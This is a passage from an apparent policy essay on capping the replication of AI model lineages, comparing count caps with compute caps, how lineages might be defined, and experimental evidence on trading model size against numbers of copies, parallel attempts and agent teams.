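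Newer models also tend to use more compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. If compute per task at the frontier rises threefold a year, a quota that lets today's best model complete 1,000 tasks an hour would let the best model three years from now complete only 37, though these might be tasks that no model can do today. An operator can therefore use efficiency gains to do more of the tasks that models can already do, or to run a more capable model on fewer tasks.

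To hold the amount of work constant, the regulator would have to lower B as efficiency improved. If efficiency improved 3.22-fold a year, a cap of 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would fall to 3 × 10¹⁴ after three years. Fixing this schedule in advance would be risky because efficiency might improve at a different rate. At 1.54-fold a year, the lineage could do only a ninth of its original work after three years, and at 6.75-fold it could do nine times as much. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic and hardware progress among the limits of compute regulation and recommend reviewing the controls periodically. A regulator could measure efficiency each year, but developers would then have a reason to keep their most efficient models out of the test.

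### Which models share a quota

If an operator can easily start new lineages, each one brings a new quota, and the cap limits very little. The rule for what belongs to a lineage therefore matters as much as the size of B.

The simplest test of whether a model belongs to a lineage is whether its developer started from the weights of another member. This covers compressed copies, *fine-tuned* models (those trained further for a particular purpose) and larger models built around a trained one. *Beyond Training* lists fine-tuning, the reuse of components and model expansion among the ways to get around current thresholds for training compute. All three start from an existing model, so this test would cover them.

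A developer can escape this test only by training a model from scratch. For the 100-billion-weight model, that takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which a quota of 10¹⁶ FLOP per second provides in 19 years. Few developers would use that much compute to get a second quota of that size. But a quota of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second provides that much in 69 days, so the test is weakest for the largest lineages, whose developers might well find a second quota worth the training compute.

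A lineage can also include too much. If a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of strangers may build on them, and they would all share one quota. Some developers merge the weights of two models, which gives the resulting model two lineages.

A model can also inherit much from another model without inheriting its weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model, the student, on text written by an existing model, the teacher. The student may acquire much of the teacher's ability and manner even if its architecture is different. If the cap is meant to slow selection, distillation should count as descent, because it passes traits from one model to the other. But it is hard to decide how much learning from another model should count, since AI-written text is now so common online that almost any new model has learned something from many older ones.

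A rule could count a student model toward its teacher's lineage only if a minimum share of the student's training text came from the teacher, or it could count the student's compute in proportion to that share. Under the proportional rule, a student that took 30% of its training text from one teacher and uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would add 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to the lineage's use. Dean and Larsen's logs would provide some of the evidence, because they record whether a company trains on its models' answers to customers, but they would not show whether a customer had trained a model on those answers.

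*Common control* ignores descent and pools all the models that one owner runs. A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 uses a similar test, though it restricts access to chips, not replication. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that they will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies from certain countries, including China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which weights operations by bits, or roughly 760 H100s. A company counts as coming from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. BIS (2026), which issued the rule, says that it should prevent companies from using remote access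 to get round existing export restrictions. A lineage cap would need similar provisions to stop operators from avoiding it by splitting their models among subsidiaries and sites.

The three tests often disagree about whether a second model shares the quota of the first:

| Second model | Weights | Outputs | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another firm fine-tunes the published first model on its own documents | Yes | No | No |
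| A competitor trains a new model on the first model's answers | No | Yes | No |
| The same firm trains a successor from scratch on human-written text | No | No | Yes |
| The same firm distils a smaller model with a new architecture | No | Yes | Yes |

Pooling models that meet any of the tests would group too many together, because the connections form chains. Suppose one firm owns models A and B, a competitor trains C on B's answers, and a university fine-tunes C to make D. All four would share a quota, and before long most of the industry might. Choosing the test to suit the cap's purpose would be better. Weights and outputs matter for selection because traits pass from model to model through them. Common control matters more for power, although copies with the same goals might act together even under different owners.

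### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose an algorithmic corporation, or *A-corp*, that is owned by humans and run by AIs. It could avoid the need to trace descent because it treats the AIs that share a resource account as one unit. The owners give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the law recognises a contract or payment as the A-corp's only if it carries this certificate. The manager can give other AIs limited permissions, for example to spend a certain sum. Those AIs may be copies of the manager or different models.

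The expectation that an A-corp would admit only AIs that share its goals rests on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis. The thesis is that an AI needs resources to achieve any goal, and compute to run at all. An AI with different goals might spend the A-corp's compute on its own projects, or break the law and leave the A-corp to pay the damages. Managers will sometimes choose badly, but A-corps that do so often will waste their resources and run out of compute. The surviving A-corps should each pursue a coherent set of goals, much as a single agent would.

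A regulator could attach a compute cap to each A-corp's account. Adding a copy and enlarging a model would both count against the cap, and the regulator would not have to establish which model descended from which. But one owner could found ten A-corps, run the same model in all of them and get ten times the cap. To prevent that, the regulator would have to pool A-corps by owner or by model, which would again require it to determine who controls each A-corp or which models share a lineage.

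The A-corp also relies on selection, which many supporters of a cap want to slow. A-corps that manage their compute well outlast those that do not, and this is partly what makes them internally coherent. Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp to make AI agents legally accountable, and such competition is useful for that purpose. But in a scheme meant to restrain selection among AI systems, it would favour the AI managers best at acquiring and keeping compute.

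## What each cap permits when a lineage grows one larger model

A cap on replication can fail even if every operator obeys it, because copying is only one way for a lineage to grow. Set out in steps, the growth loophole is this argument:

1. A society caps a lineage in order to limit some quantity that rises when the lineage copies itself.
2. The same quantity rises when the operator enlarges a model instead.
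3. The cap takes no account of a model's size.
4. So an operator who has reached the cap can keep raising the quantity, and the cap fails.

The first premise holds for any useful cap. Whether the second holds depends on the cap's purpose, and whether the third holds depends on what the cap measures.

### One lineage under both caps

The lineage in the earlier example runs 1,000 copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters, each at 50 tokens per second. Together they use 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so the lineage is exactly at both a count cap of 1,000 copies and a compute cap of 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Suppose the operator then acquires a model a hundred times larger, with 10 trillion active parameters. One copy of it at 50 tokens per second uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as much as 100 of the old copies.

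| Copies | Active parameters | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, all | FLOP per second | Count cap of 1,000 | Compute cap of 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 billion | 50 | 50,000 | 10¹⁶ | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1,000 | 10 trillion | 50 | 50,000 | 10¹⁸ | Allowed | 100 times over |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 50 | 500 | 10¹⁶ | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1 | 10 trillion | 500 | 500 | 10¹⁶ | Allowed | Allowed |
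| 10,000 | 10 billion | 50 | 500,000 | 10¹⁶ | 10 times over | Allowed |

Under the count cap, the operator can replace every copy with the large model. The lineage still has 1,000 copies but uses a hundred times as much compute, and an even larger model could use more. The third premise is therefore true of a count cap, whatever the size of the model.

This is not true of a compute cap, under which an operator at the limit has to give up copies to run a larger model at the same speed. The number of copies times the active parameters times the speed cannot exceed 5 × 10¹⁵ (half of B, because each parameter takes two FLOP per token). Each large copy replaces 100 small ones, so an operator who switches entirely to the large model goes from 1,000 copies to 10 and loses 99% of the lineage's tokens. The cap still allows the operator to put the whole quota into one model.

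Hardware may stop the operator sooner. The estimate of two FLOP per active parameter leaves out limits on the speed and capacity of memory, which, as *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) notes, dominate for larger models. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out the shortest time in which a group of chips can produce one token. Spreading a model over more chips cuts the time they need to read its weights but adds to the time they spend exchanging results, so beyond some number of chips the model gets slower, however much the operator is willing to pay. For a model that needs many chips, the minimum time per token is

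3 × (a² × b)^(1/3) − 2a

Here a is the number of layers times the exchanges per layer times the delay of each exchange, and b is the time a single chip would take to read all the weights. Erdil uses four exchanges per layer and a delay of one microsecond. If the 10-trillion-parameter model has 200 layers, a is 0.8 milliseconds. With 4-bit weights and chips that read 8 terabytes per second, b is 0.625 seconds, and the formula gives a top speed of about 49 tokens per second. Erdil calls this version of the model crude, though it roughly matches the speeds that commercial providers offer. An operator could therefore just about run ten large copies at 50 tokens per second, but not one copy at 500. The operator could still devote the whole quota to one problem by having the large model make ten attempts at it in parallel.

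### Which purposes growth defeats

If the aim is to keep any one lineage from becoming too powerful, model size matters. Larger models solve harder problems, as *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found, although each added parameter helps less. Under a count cap, operators still have a reason to build larger models despite these diminishing returns, because a larger model still counts as one copy and even a small gain is worth having. Diminishing returns matter a great deal under a compute cap, where running a larger model means running fewer copies.

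The second premise holds for selection if success means how much compute people allocate to a lineage, which is how Harris defines fitness. It is harder to say whether growth without copying drives selection.

In elections and other institutions that count individuals, a lineage can't get around the count cap by growing a larger model. A model with 10 trillion parameters casts one vote, like the smaller model it replaced. The compute cap does have a loophole here, because a lineage that shrinks its model to 10 billion parameters gets 10,000 voters out of the same quota.

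An analysis that holds model size fixed can easily miss this loophole. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) simulates AI copying under scarce compute, with 16 service providers and 16 exact copies of their planning programs. They compete for four compute slots to do 64 route-planning tasks. Under one of its three sets of rules, each task is a duty of the whole lineage, and any member can fulfill it by doing the work. Because the planners multiply only by exact copying, the four slots limit both how many run and how much compute they use. If a planner could grow, the rules would also have to define the size of a slot.

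### How lineages grow

The most direct way to grow is to train a larger successor from scratch. At 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of training compute, a model with 10 trillion parameters needs 200 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 2,000 times the compute used to train the 100-billion-parameter model. Training would take 38,000 years on the lineage's inference quota, so the operator needs separate training hardware. Machines that sustain 10²¹ FLOP per second would finish in 139 days.

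This expense is the main practical obstacle to the growth loophole, and neither cap creates it. A count cap may even make operators more willing to pay it, because once they can't add copies, they have fewer other uses for the money they would have spent running them.

In *model expansion*, a developer builds a larger network, fills part of it with the weights of the lineage's existing model and continues training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) treats this as a way to stay below legal thresholds for training compute. It reports that expansion takes 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch. The 76% figure comes from an image-recognition model. Two language models that started from networks half their size took 45% and 23% less.

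Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, tested how far expansion can go. Their method has three steps:

1. Multiply the old weights by 0.4, so that they don't dominate what the larger model learns.
2. Place them in larger matrices and fill the remaining space with zeros.
3. Add a little random noise to every weight, so that the new parts can learn different things from one another.

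The enlarged model at first performs worse than its parent, but it recovers within a few training steps. The researchers trained language models of 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters and compared expanded models with models of the same size trained from scratch. Doubling the size gave the most reliable benefit. The advantage shrank with longer training. It also shrank with larger jumps, and beyond a certain ratio training from scratch did just as well. Their explanation is that the old weights provide a good starting point only while they make up a fair share of the new model. In a hundredfold jump, the old weights would make up 1% of the network, so the start would be close to random.

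An operator could instead double the model's size seven times, making it 128 times larger. Each doubling quadruples the compute needed for compute-optimal training, so if every stage gets full training, all the stages together use about a third more compute than the last one alone. Growing the model this way then takes less compute than training the final model from scratch only if expansion saves more than a quarter of the compute at each stage. Some of the savings that Pistillo and Villalobos report are larger than that, and some are smaller. However, the intermediate models would be usable, so the operator could earn money from each while preparing the next.

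Another approach enlarges the model partway through a single training run. In the full runs of *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025), a much shallower network trains for the first 80% of the steps, and the model runs at full depth only for the last 20%. Mallik and colleagues say that developers have rarely used expansion in production so far. They tested models far smaller than those a cap would probably cover, but they note that their results agree with trends others have reported above a billion parameters.

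If lineage is judged by weights, an expanded model belongs to its parent's lineage. Under a count cap, this classification does nothing to limit the model's growth, because the new model replaces its parent and the count stays the same.

A lineage can also grow without new weights, by reasoning for longer about each task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks at once. In the example, a copy that writes 10,000 tokens per task finishes one in 200 seconds. If it writes a million tokens at the same size and speed, it needs five and a half hours. It can't do other work in the meantime, so even under a count cap, this kind of growth reduces the number of tasks the operator can complete in a given time.

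The count cap stops working when the reasoning happens in parallel. The server with 64 conversations can use all of them to attempt one problem, then keep the best answer. The cap would cover this only if it counted conversations and treated each attempt as one.

Ord cites an estimate that increasing inference tenfold improves performance about as much as increasing pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by a factor of 3 to 10. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the gains run out once inference has increased by a factor of 100 to 1,000 for most tasks, and by 100,000 to a million for mathematics and coding. Unlike a model's size, the amount of reasoning can vary from one task to the next, so an operator under a compute cap might use a thousand times the usual compute on a hard proof and return to the usual amount an hour later to answer customers.

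### What a compute cap does not measure

Under a compute cap, an operator uses more of its allowance when it adds active parameters, runs the model faster or has it reason for longer. Improvements that don't increase the model's FLOP per token use no more of the allowance, and for these the third premise is also true of the compute cap.

Better training is the clearest case. Ord describes how DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned to play. It began as a neural network with random weights that took a board position and produced suggested moves and an estimated chance of winning. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times before each move, and so played much better than the network alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search would choose, then repeated the cycle with the improved network for 40 days. By the end, the program was rated 5,185 with search.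 Without search, the network was rated 3,055, the level of a human professional, and running it once took no more compute than on the first day.

Ord thinks a similar cycle might work for language models, which would learn to give immediately the answers they used to reach by long reasoning. He is unsure how far it would go, and noted in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a lab do it successfully. Ordinary fine-tuning already gives smaller improvements of this kind. In three model families that Pistillo and Villalobos examine, it raised test scores, sometimes considerably, using less than 10% of the original training compute.

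Researchers at Tsinghua University have tried to measure the overall trend using capability density, which is the number of parameters needed to reach a model's level of performance divided by the number the model actually has. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), they fitted their *densing law* to 29 open models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, density grows 12-fold in a year, so a model with 100 billion parameters could do what had required 1.2 trillion a year earlier, at a twelfth of the running cost. This is much faster than the threefold annual gain that Gundlach and colleagues derived from prices, which may partly be because the law follows the densest model of each period, not the typical one.

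Developers have found ways to make a model of fixed size reason better, but the trend apparently does not extend to how many facts it knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual knowledge in 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy at a given size should have risen by 1.3 percentage points a month. It rose by 0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero.

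An operator who wants a more knowledgeable model therefore needs more parameters, though perhaps not more active ones. Suppose the model grows from 100 billion weights to 2 trillion but still uses only 100 billion for each token. Its FLOP per token stays the same, the lineage stays at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and the new model counts the same as the old one under both caps. The operator's gain is uncertain, because it depends on how well a model can use knowledge spread over weights that are mostly inactive at any moment. A cap on chip-hours would capture some of this growth. At two bytes per weight, the file grows from 200 gigabytes to 4 terabytes, so just holding it takes 50 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, up from 3.

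A cap on inference also leaves training compute unlimited, and training compute can substitute for inference. If ten times the inference is worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training, then ten times the pre-training is worth between 10 and about 125 times the inference. An operator at the cap could get the benefit of a quota many times larger by training a better model of the same size, as long as this exchange rate held that far. Thresholds on training compute, such as the one in the EU AI Act, leave inference unlimited instead. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵, that might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes to measure ability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, which it describes as imperfect. On that measure, a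 lineage whose inference is held constant can still improve through more training, but more slowly.

Some computation is hard to classify as either training or inference. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself to produce training data, running its network in each game as it would in a match. If a regulator classes such computation as training, an operator can run a model without limit so long as another model learns from the results. Classing it as inference would bring it under the cap, so improving a model this way would use up much of the operator's allowance.

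Even a strict cap on training would leave room for improvement, because developers can test many new methods with little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimated how much compute past innovations had needed and which of them would have been possible under various caps. It concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

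### Could one vast mind defeat the cap?

Growth might also matter morally. Shulman and Bostrom define a *super-beneficiary* as a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and a *super-patient* as one with higher moral status than a human. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from others' sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. If such beings are possible, a lineage with a single member could have a stronger claim on a society's resources than a million people.

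Shulman and Bostrom's list of routes to super-beneficiaries starts with fast copying. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Questions about and Objections to* *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* objects that this conflates an individual who outweighs others with a large group that outweighs them collectively. The objection is a good one, and the distinction matters here because a count cap restricts only the group.

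How well a compute cap does depends on how welfare grows with the size of a mind. Shulman and Bostrom consider both possibilities. If welfare grows more slowly than cost, a given budget yields the most welfare in vast numbers of tiny minds. If it grows faster, a few giant minds yield the most. Suppose for the sake of argument that the copies in the example have welfare at all, and that the capacity for it rises as some power of the compute each one uses. Replacing the small model with the large one would then change the lineage's total capacity as follows:

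| Welfare capacity of one copy | 1,000 large copies, under the count cap | 10 large copies, under the compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Grows as the square root of compute | 10 times the original total | One tenth |
| Grows in proportion to compute | 100 times | No change |
| Grows as compute to the power 1.5 | 1,000 times | 10 times |

The count cap fails in every row, while the compute cap fails only in the last, where concentrating the quota in fewer minds strengthens the lineage's claims. Running a mind faster makes no difference under a compute cap if, as Bostrom and Shulman hold, subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. One copy running at ten times the speed would then have as much experience as ten copies at normal speed and use as much of the quota.

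Nobody knows which row is right. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked experts what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the creation of the first digital mind, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was zero, but the mean was 23.1% because a minority gave much higher estimates. Some experts doubted that anyone would have a commercial reason to build such a mind when many small systems would be cheaper and easier to manage. Caviola and Saad note that a digital mind could expand by acquiring more chips, which no human brain can do.

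The answer also depends on how a society measures minds. Shiller scores AI systems from 1 to 3 on each of five traits, such as stable goals and general intelligence, and squares the total to get a degree of "mindedness". Totals range from 5 to 15, so the most minded system counts for only nine times as much as the least. A society that used this scale would have little to fear from one very large model, because no amount of compute could raise its score above the maximum. But Shiller designed the scale to estimate populations, not to settle moral claims.

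A mind could also become a super-beneficiary without being larger. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could build minds that feel pleasure more often or more intensely than humans do. If such a mind needed no more compute than an ordinary one, which is possible, a lineage could multiply its moral claims without adding copies or compute, and neither cap would prevent this.

Whether strong moral claims turn into money or power depends on a society's institutions. Suppose the state that paid 10 million people a basic income of $10,000 each instead divided the same money in proportion to capacity for welfare. One mind with 10 million times a human's capacity would receive half, leaving $5,000 for each person. If payments were equal, it would receive only one share, so a cap on the number of copies would protect the budget.

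Each voter already gets an equal vote, though a very large model could still persuade other voters. Bostrom and Shulman think freedom of speech may need to be adapted for AI systems with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws restrict what billionaires may do with their money. They also suggest that whoever creates duplicates might have to share one vote with them. Under that rule, the lineage would have one vote whether it ran 1,000 copies or one enormous model.

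## How far size can replace numbers

Under a compute cap, an operator who wants a larger model has to run fewer copies. This raises the lineage's total output only if the gain from larger copies exceeds the loss from having fewer of them.

### A simple model of returns

Let V be a lineage's output, n the number of its copies and c the compute behind each token, as before. Suppose that

V = n^a × c^b

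The exponent a describes the returns to copying, and b describes the returns to size. If the copies do separate jobs and never interfere with each other, doubling their number doubles the work done, and a is 1. If they all work on one problem, a is usually lower.

When all copies run at the same speed, a lineage that uses its whole quota has n × c = B, in suitable units. Substituting B/c for n gives

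V = B^a × c^(b − a)

The operator does best with a few large copies if b exceeds a, because output then rises with c, and with many small copies if a exceeds b. Suppose the operator switches to copies 100 times larger. The exponents below are illustrative, not measured.

| Exponents | Output under the compute cap, with 1/100 as many copies | Output under the count cap, with as many copies as before |
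|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 0.7 | 2.5 times the original | 25 times |
| a = 0.7, b = 0.5 | 0.4 times | 10 times |

Under the count cap, growth produces a gain whenever b is above zero. The first row shows a gain under both caps, but the gain under the compute cap is only a tenth as large.

If the exponents were fixed, as the mathematical model assumes, the operator would do best either to put everything into one copy or to keep shrinking the copies forever. In practice, the exponents change with size. Enlarging an AI model helps a lot when it is too small for the job, but little when it already does the job well. The operator should therefore enlarge the copies until b falls to a, when another 1% of size adds no more than another 1% of copies would. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of where that point lies, because they compare ways of spending roughly the same inference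 compute or number of tokens.

### A larger model or more attempts

The simplest way to use many copies on one problem is to have each attempt it independently and keep any correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a small model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, and a model a hundred times larger solves it in 60%. The small model can make 100 attempts with the compute the large model uses for one, and the chance that at least one is correct is 99.4%. On a harder problem that the small model solves in 0.1% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 is correct is only 9.5%.

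Studies from 2024 found that small models making many attempts could match larger ones at equal compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, examined this trade-off between size and number of attempts with 106 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. In their direct comparison, every model had the same training compute and the same inference budget, so smaller models could make more attempts. On LAMBADA, a task in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters and about 27 attempts succeeded on 49.9% of passages, while one with 455 million parameters and about two attempts succeeded on 27.3%. Smaller models also did better on the other seven tasks.

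Part of that advantage came from training. With equal training compute, a smaller model can be trained on more text, and the 37-million-parameter model was trained on about 12 times as much as the larger model. Roberts and colleagues also counted a success if any attempt was right, which assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer without extra work. All their models were much smaller than the systems that a cap would cover.

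Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, reached a different conclusion with larger models, mainly because they measured resource use differently. They tested the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and programming problems, again counting a success if any attempt was right. When they counted only FLOP, repeated attempts by small models reached high accuracy with the fewest FLOP. When they also counted moving data in and out of memory, using extra compute for a larger model improved accuracy more than using it for further attempts, up to about 14 billion parameters. Beyond that size, further attempts improved accuracy more. In a second family of models, the threshold was 7 billion.

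The reason is that each conversation's key-value cache grows much more slowly than the model does. For 32,000 tokens of text, the smallest Qwen3 model needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache, almost three times the size of its weights. The largest has more than 50 times as many parameters but needs only 8 gigabytes. Twenty attempts by a small model therefore use a lot of memory relative to the arithmetic they involve.

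The unit of a compute cap can therefore affect whether a lineage grows by adding copies or by using larger models. Under a FLOP cap, swarms of small models appear to use little of the allowance. A chip-hour cap also counts time spent waiting for memory, which gives operators a reason to run somewhat larger models.

### Checking answers and sharing errors

Many attempts are of little use if nobody can tell which one is right. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) reports results for a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science and coding tests. Going from 8 attempts to 16 raised the chance that at least one was right from 58.1% to 62.6%. But when the most common answer was chosen, the same increase raised accuracy only from 39.4% to 39.5%. Accuracy with a single attempt was 37%.

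If V is the share of problems solved, these figures imply that a was about 0.11 over this range with a perfect way to recognise right answers, and about 0.004 with voting. Both are far below 1, the value when each copy has its own job, so even modest returns to size would favour a larger model on a single hard problem.

Most real checkers are useful but imperfect. Software tests miss bugs, and models that judge answers make mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that if a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, success levels off at the checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a model is right in 10 of every 100 attempts, the checker accepts 9 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so the accepted answer is right half the time, however many attempts the operator runs. If a larger, stronger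 model is right in 50 of every 100 attempts, the same checker accepts 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so the accepted answer is right 90% of the time, a rate the smaller model cannot reach by making more attempts.

Voting works badly because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. By a standard formula in statistics, the average of n votes whose errors have correlation ρ is only as reliable as the average of

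n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. If ρ is 0.1, then 1,000 copies are worth about 10 independent voters, and a million copies are worth no more than 10 either. Mixing in a different model should help, but it may not help much. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 2.5 7B. The correlation fell by 0.175, yet voting accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

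### One long effort or several short ones

An operator can also give one copy more time on a problem. In the formula, c then stands for the compute used in each attempt, whether from a larger model or longer reasoning.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, measured how quickly long efforts stop producing improvements. They gave four coding agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as writing faster programs for AI chips. They rated the best solution so far on the Elo scale, which is used in chess to turn wins and losses into ratings.

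Independent sampling gains 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the problem. If ten attempts compete with one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the ten win 10 times out of 11. Those odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 400 points. Several agents at first gained faster than this by building on their own work. Later they all gained more slowly, and from then on starting afresh gained more than continuing.

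On one problem, packing shapes into a small area, Liu and colleagues used the crossing point to decide how to divide a budget of 100 million tokens. Three sessions did best, beating one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355. A lead of 264 points means winning about 82% of comparisons.

The agents' slowdown may not be permanent. In programming contests, the strongest human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents, apparently because they went on learning about the problem. If agents learn to do the same, a single copy will keep making useful progress for longer, and concentrating compute in fewer copies will become more effective relative to spreading it across many.

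The type of task also matters. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared single long runs with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. It tested six leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Splitting the budget helped most on stand-alone questions about medicine and other expert subjects, and least on tasks in an environment that keeps its state, such as a code repository. Starting over on a half-finished program throws away more work than starting over on a question.

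When each step depends on the one before, voting among several answers is a poor substitute for a larger model or for reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this with Google's Gemma 3 models on long sequences of simple steps. At every turn, a model answered repeatedly without reasoning, using as many tokens in total as one reasoned answer, and a vote decided which answer to use. Voting helped slightly, but it did not match a larger model that also answered without reasoning, and it fell well short of step-by-step reasoning.

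Results from other comparisons differ on whether lengthening one line of reasoning is better than running several. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that with 16,000 tokens, parallel lines of reasoning were about 22% and 47% more accurate than two methods of prolonging a single line. But in competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that with 160,000 tokens, a model that repeatedly checked and revised one solution scored about 0.49, against 0.45 for parallel attempts. Combining the two did best.

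Training may explain the difference. The programming model had gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), earlier work had not shown that off-the-shelf models get better answers by revising than by sampling in parallel. When they revise, they tend to repeat the same answers. An operator who trains a lineage to revise well can therefore get more from long reasoning without changing the model's size.

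### Teams against a single agent

Copies can also divide a task and exchange messages. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, whose members worked independently, debated as equals, reported to a coordinator, or reported to a coordinator and also talked to one another. Each system had about the same number of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial.

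The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, the single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time, while a team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time. In a planning task set in the game Minecraft, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, while the teams succeeded between 17.0% and 34.6% of the time. Across all the benchmarks and designs, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

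Records of the runs show why. In the financial task, one agent could read news about regulation while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did any necessary work.

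Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This complicates the simple model, which treats a and b as separate. If a better model leaves less for its teammates to add, then a falls as c rises, and growth makes copying less attractive.

The comparison probably gave teams an advantage. They used about as many reasoning tokens as a single agent but took 58% to 515% more turns, an overhead the paper describes as 1.6 to 6.2 times one agent's token budget. A real compute cap, measured in FLOPs, would count the text that agents reread on each turn, so some of these teams would have had to do less work.

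Coordination overhead also grows faster than team size. In the same experiments, the number of turns rose roughly with the number of agents to the power of 1.72, so doubling a team more than tripled its turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in application development, agents used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams.

Every message uses tokens twice, because one agent writes it and another reads it. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) accounts for this in a theory of teams with fixed budgets. Suppose a team has 100,000 tokens and each agent needs 5,000 for its own work. Without messages, the budget is enough for 20 agents. If each agent sends the coordinator a 500-token report, the budget is enough for 16, and with 2,500-token reports it is enough for 10. Shorter reports leave room for more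 agents but leave out more of what each agent found.

That loss is the basis of a theoretical argument for using one agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) points out that agents' messages to one another are drawn from the material they started with, so the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than that material does. One agent that sees all the material and uses it perfectly must therefore do at least as well as a team. Real models use long or cluttered material imperfectly, so a team that filters it may match or even outperform a single agent.

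Tran and Kiela tested the argument by giving a single agent and five team designs equal budgets of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require linking several facts. With 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, debating teams averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and debating teams 38.0%. At budgets of 500 tokens and above, the single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best.

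Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of 516 team configurations from nine studies also found that teams scored lower, by 4.2 percentage points on average, than a single model that could make several attempts or had matched resources. Teams beat one quick answer from a single model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they no longer did so once the single model could answer several times and vote. The audit includes data from both Kim and colleagues and Tran and Kiela, so it does not independently confirm their results. Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, which may have skewed the average.

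Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment shows how discussion can make shared errors more common. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 exam questions for three rounds. They did about as well as a simple vote among independent answers, but they ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. A user who takes agreement as a sign of reliability would trust the debaters too much.

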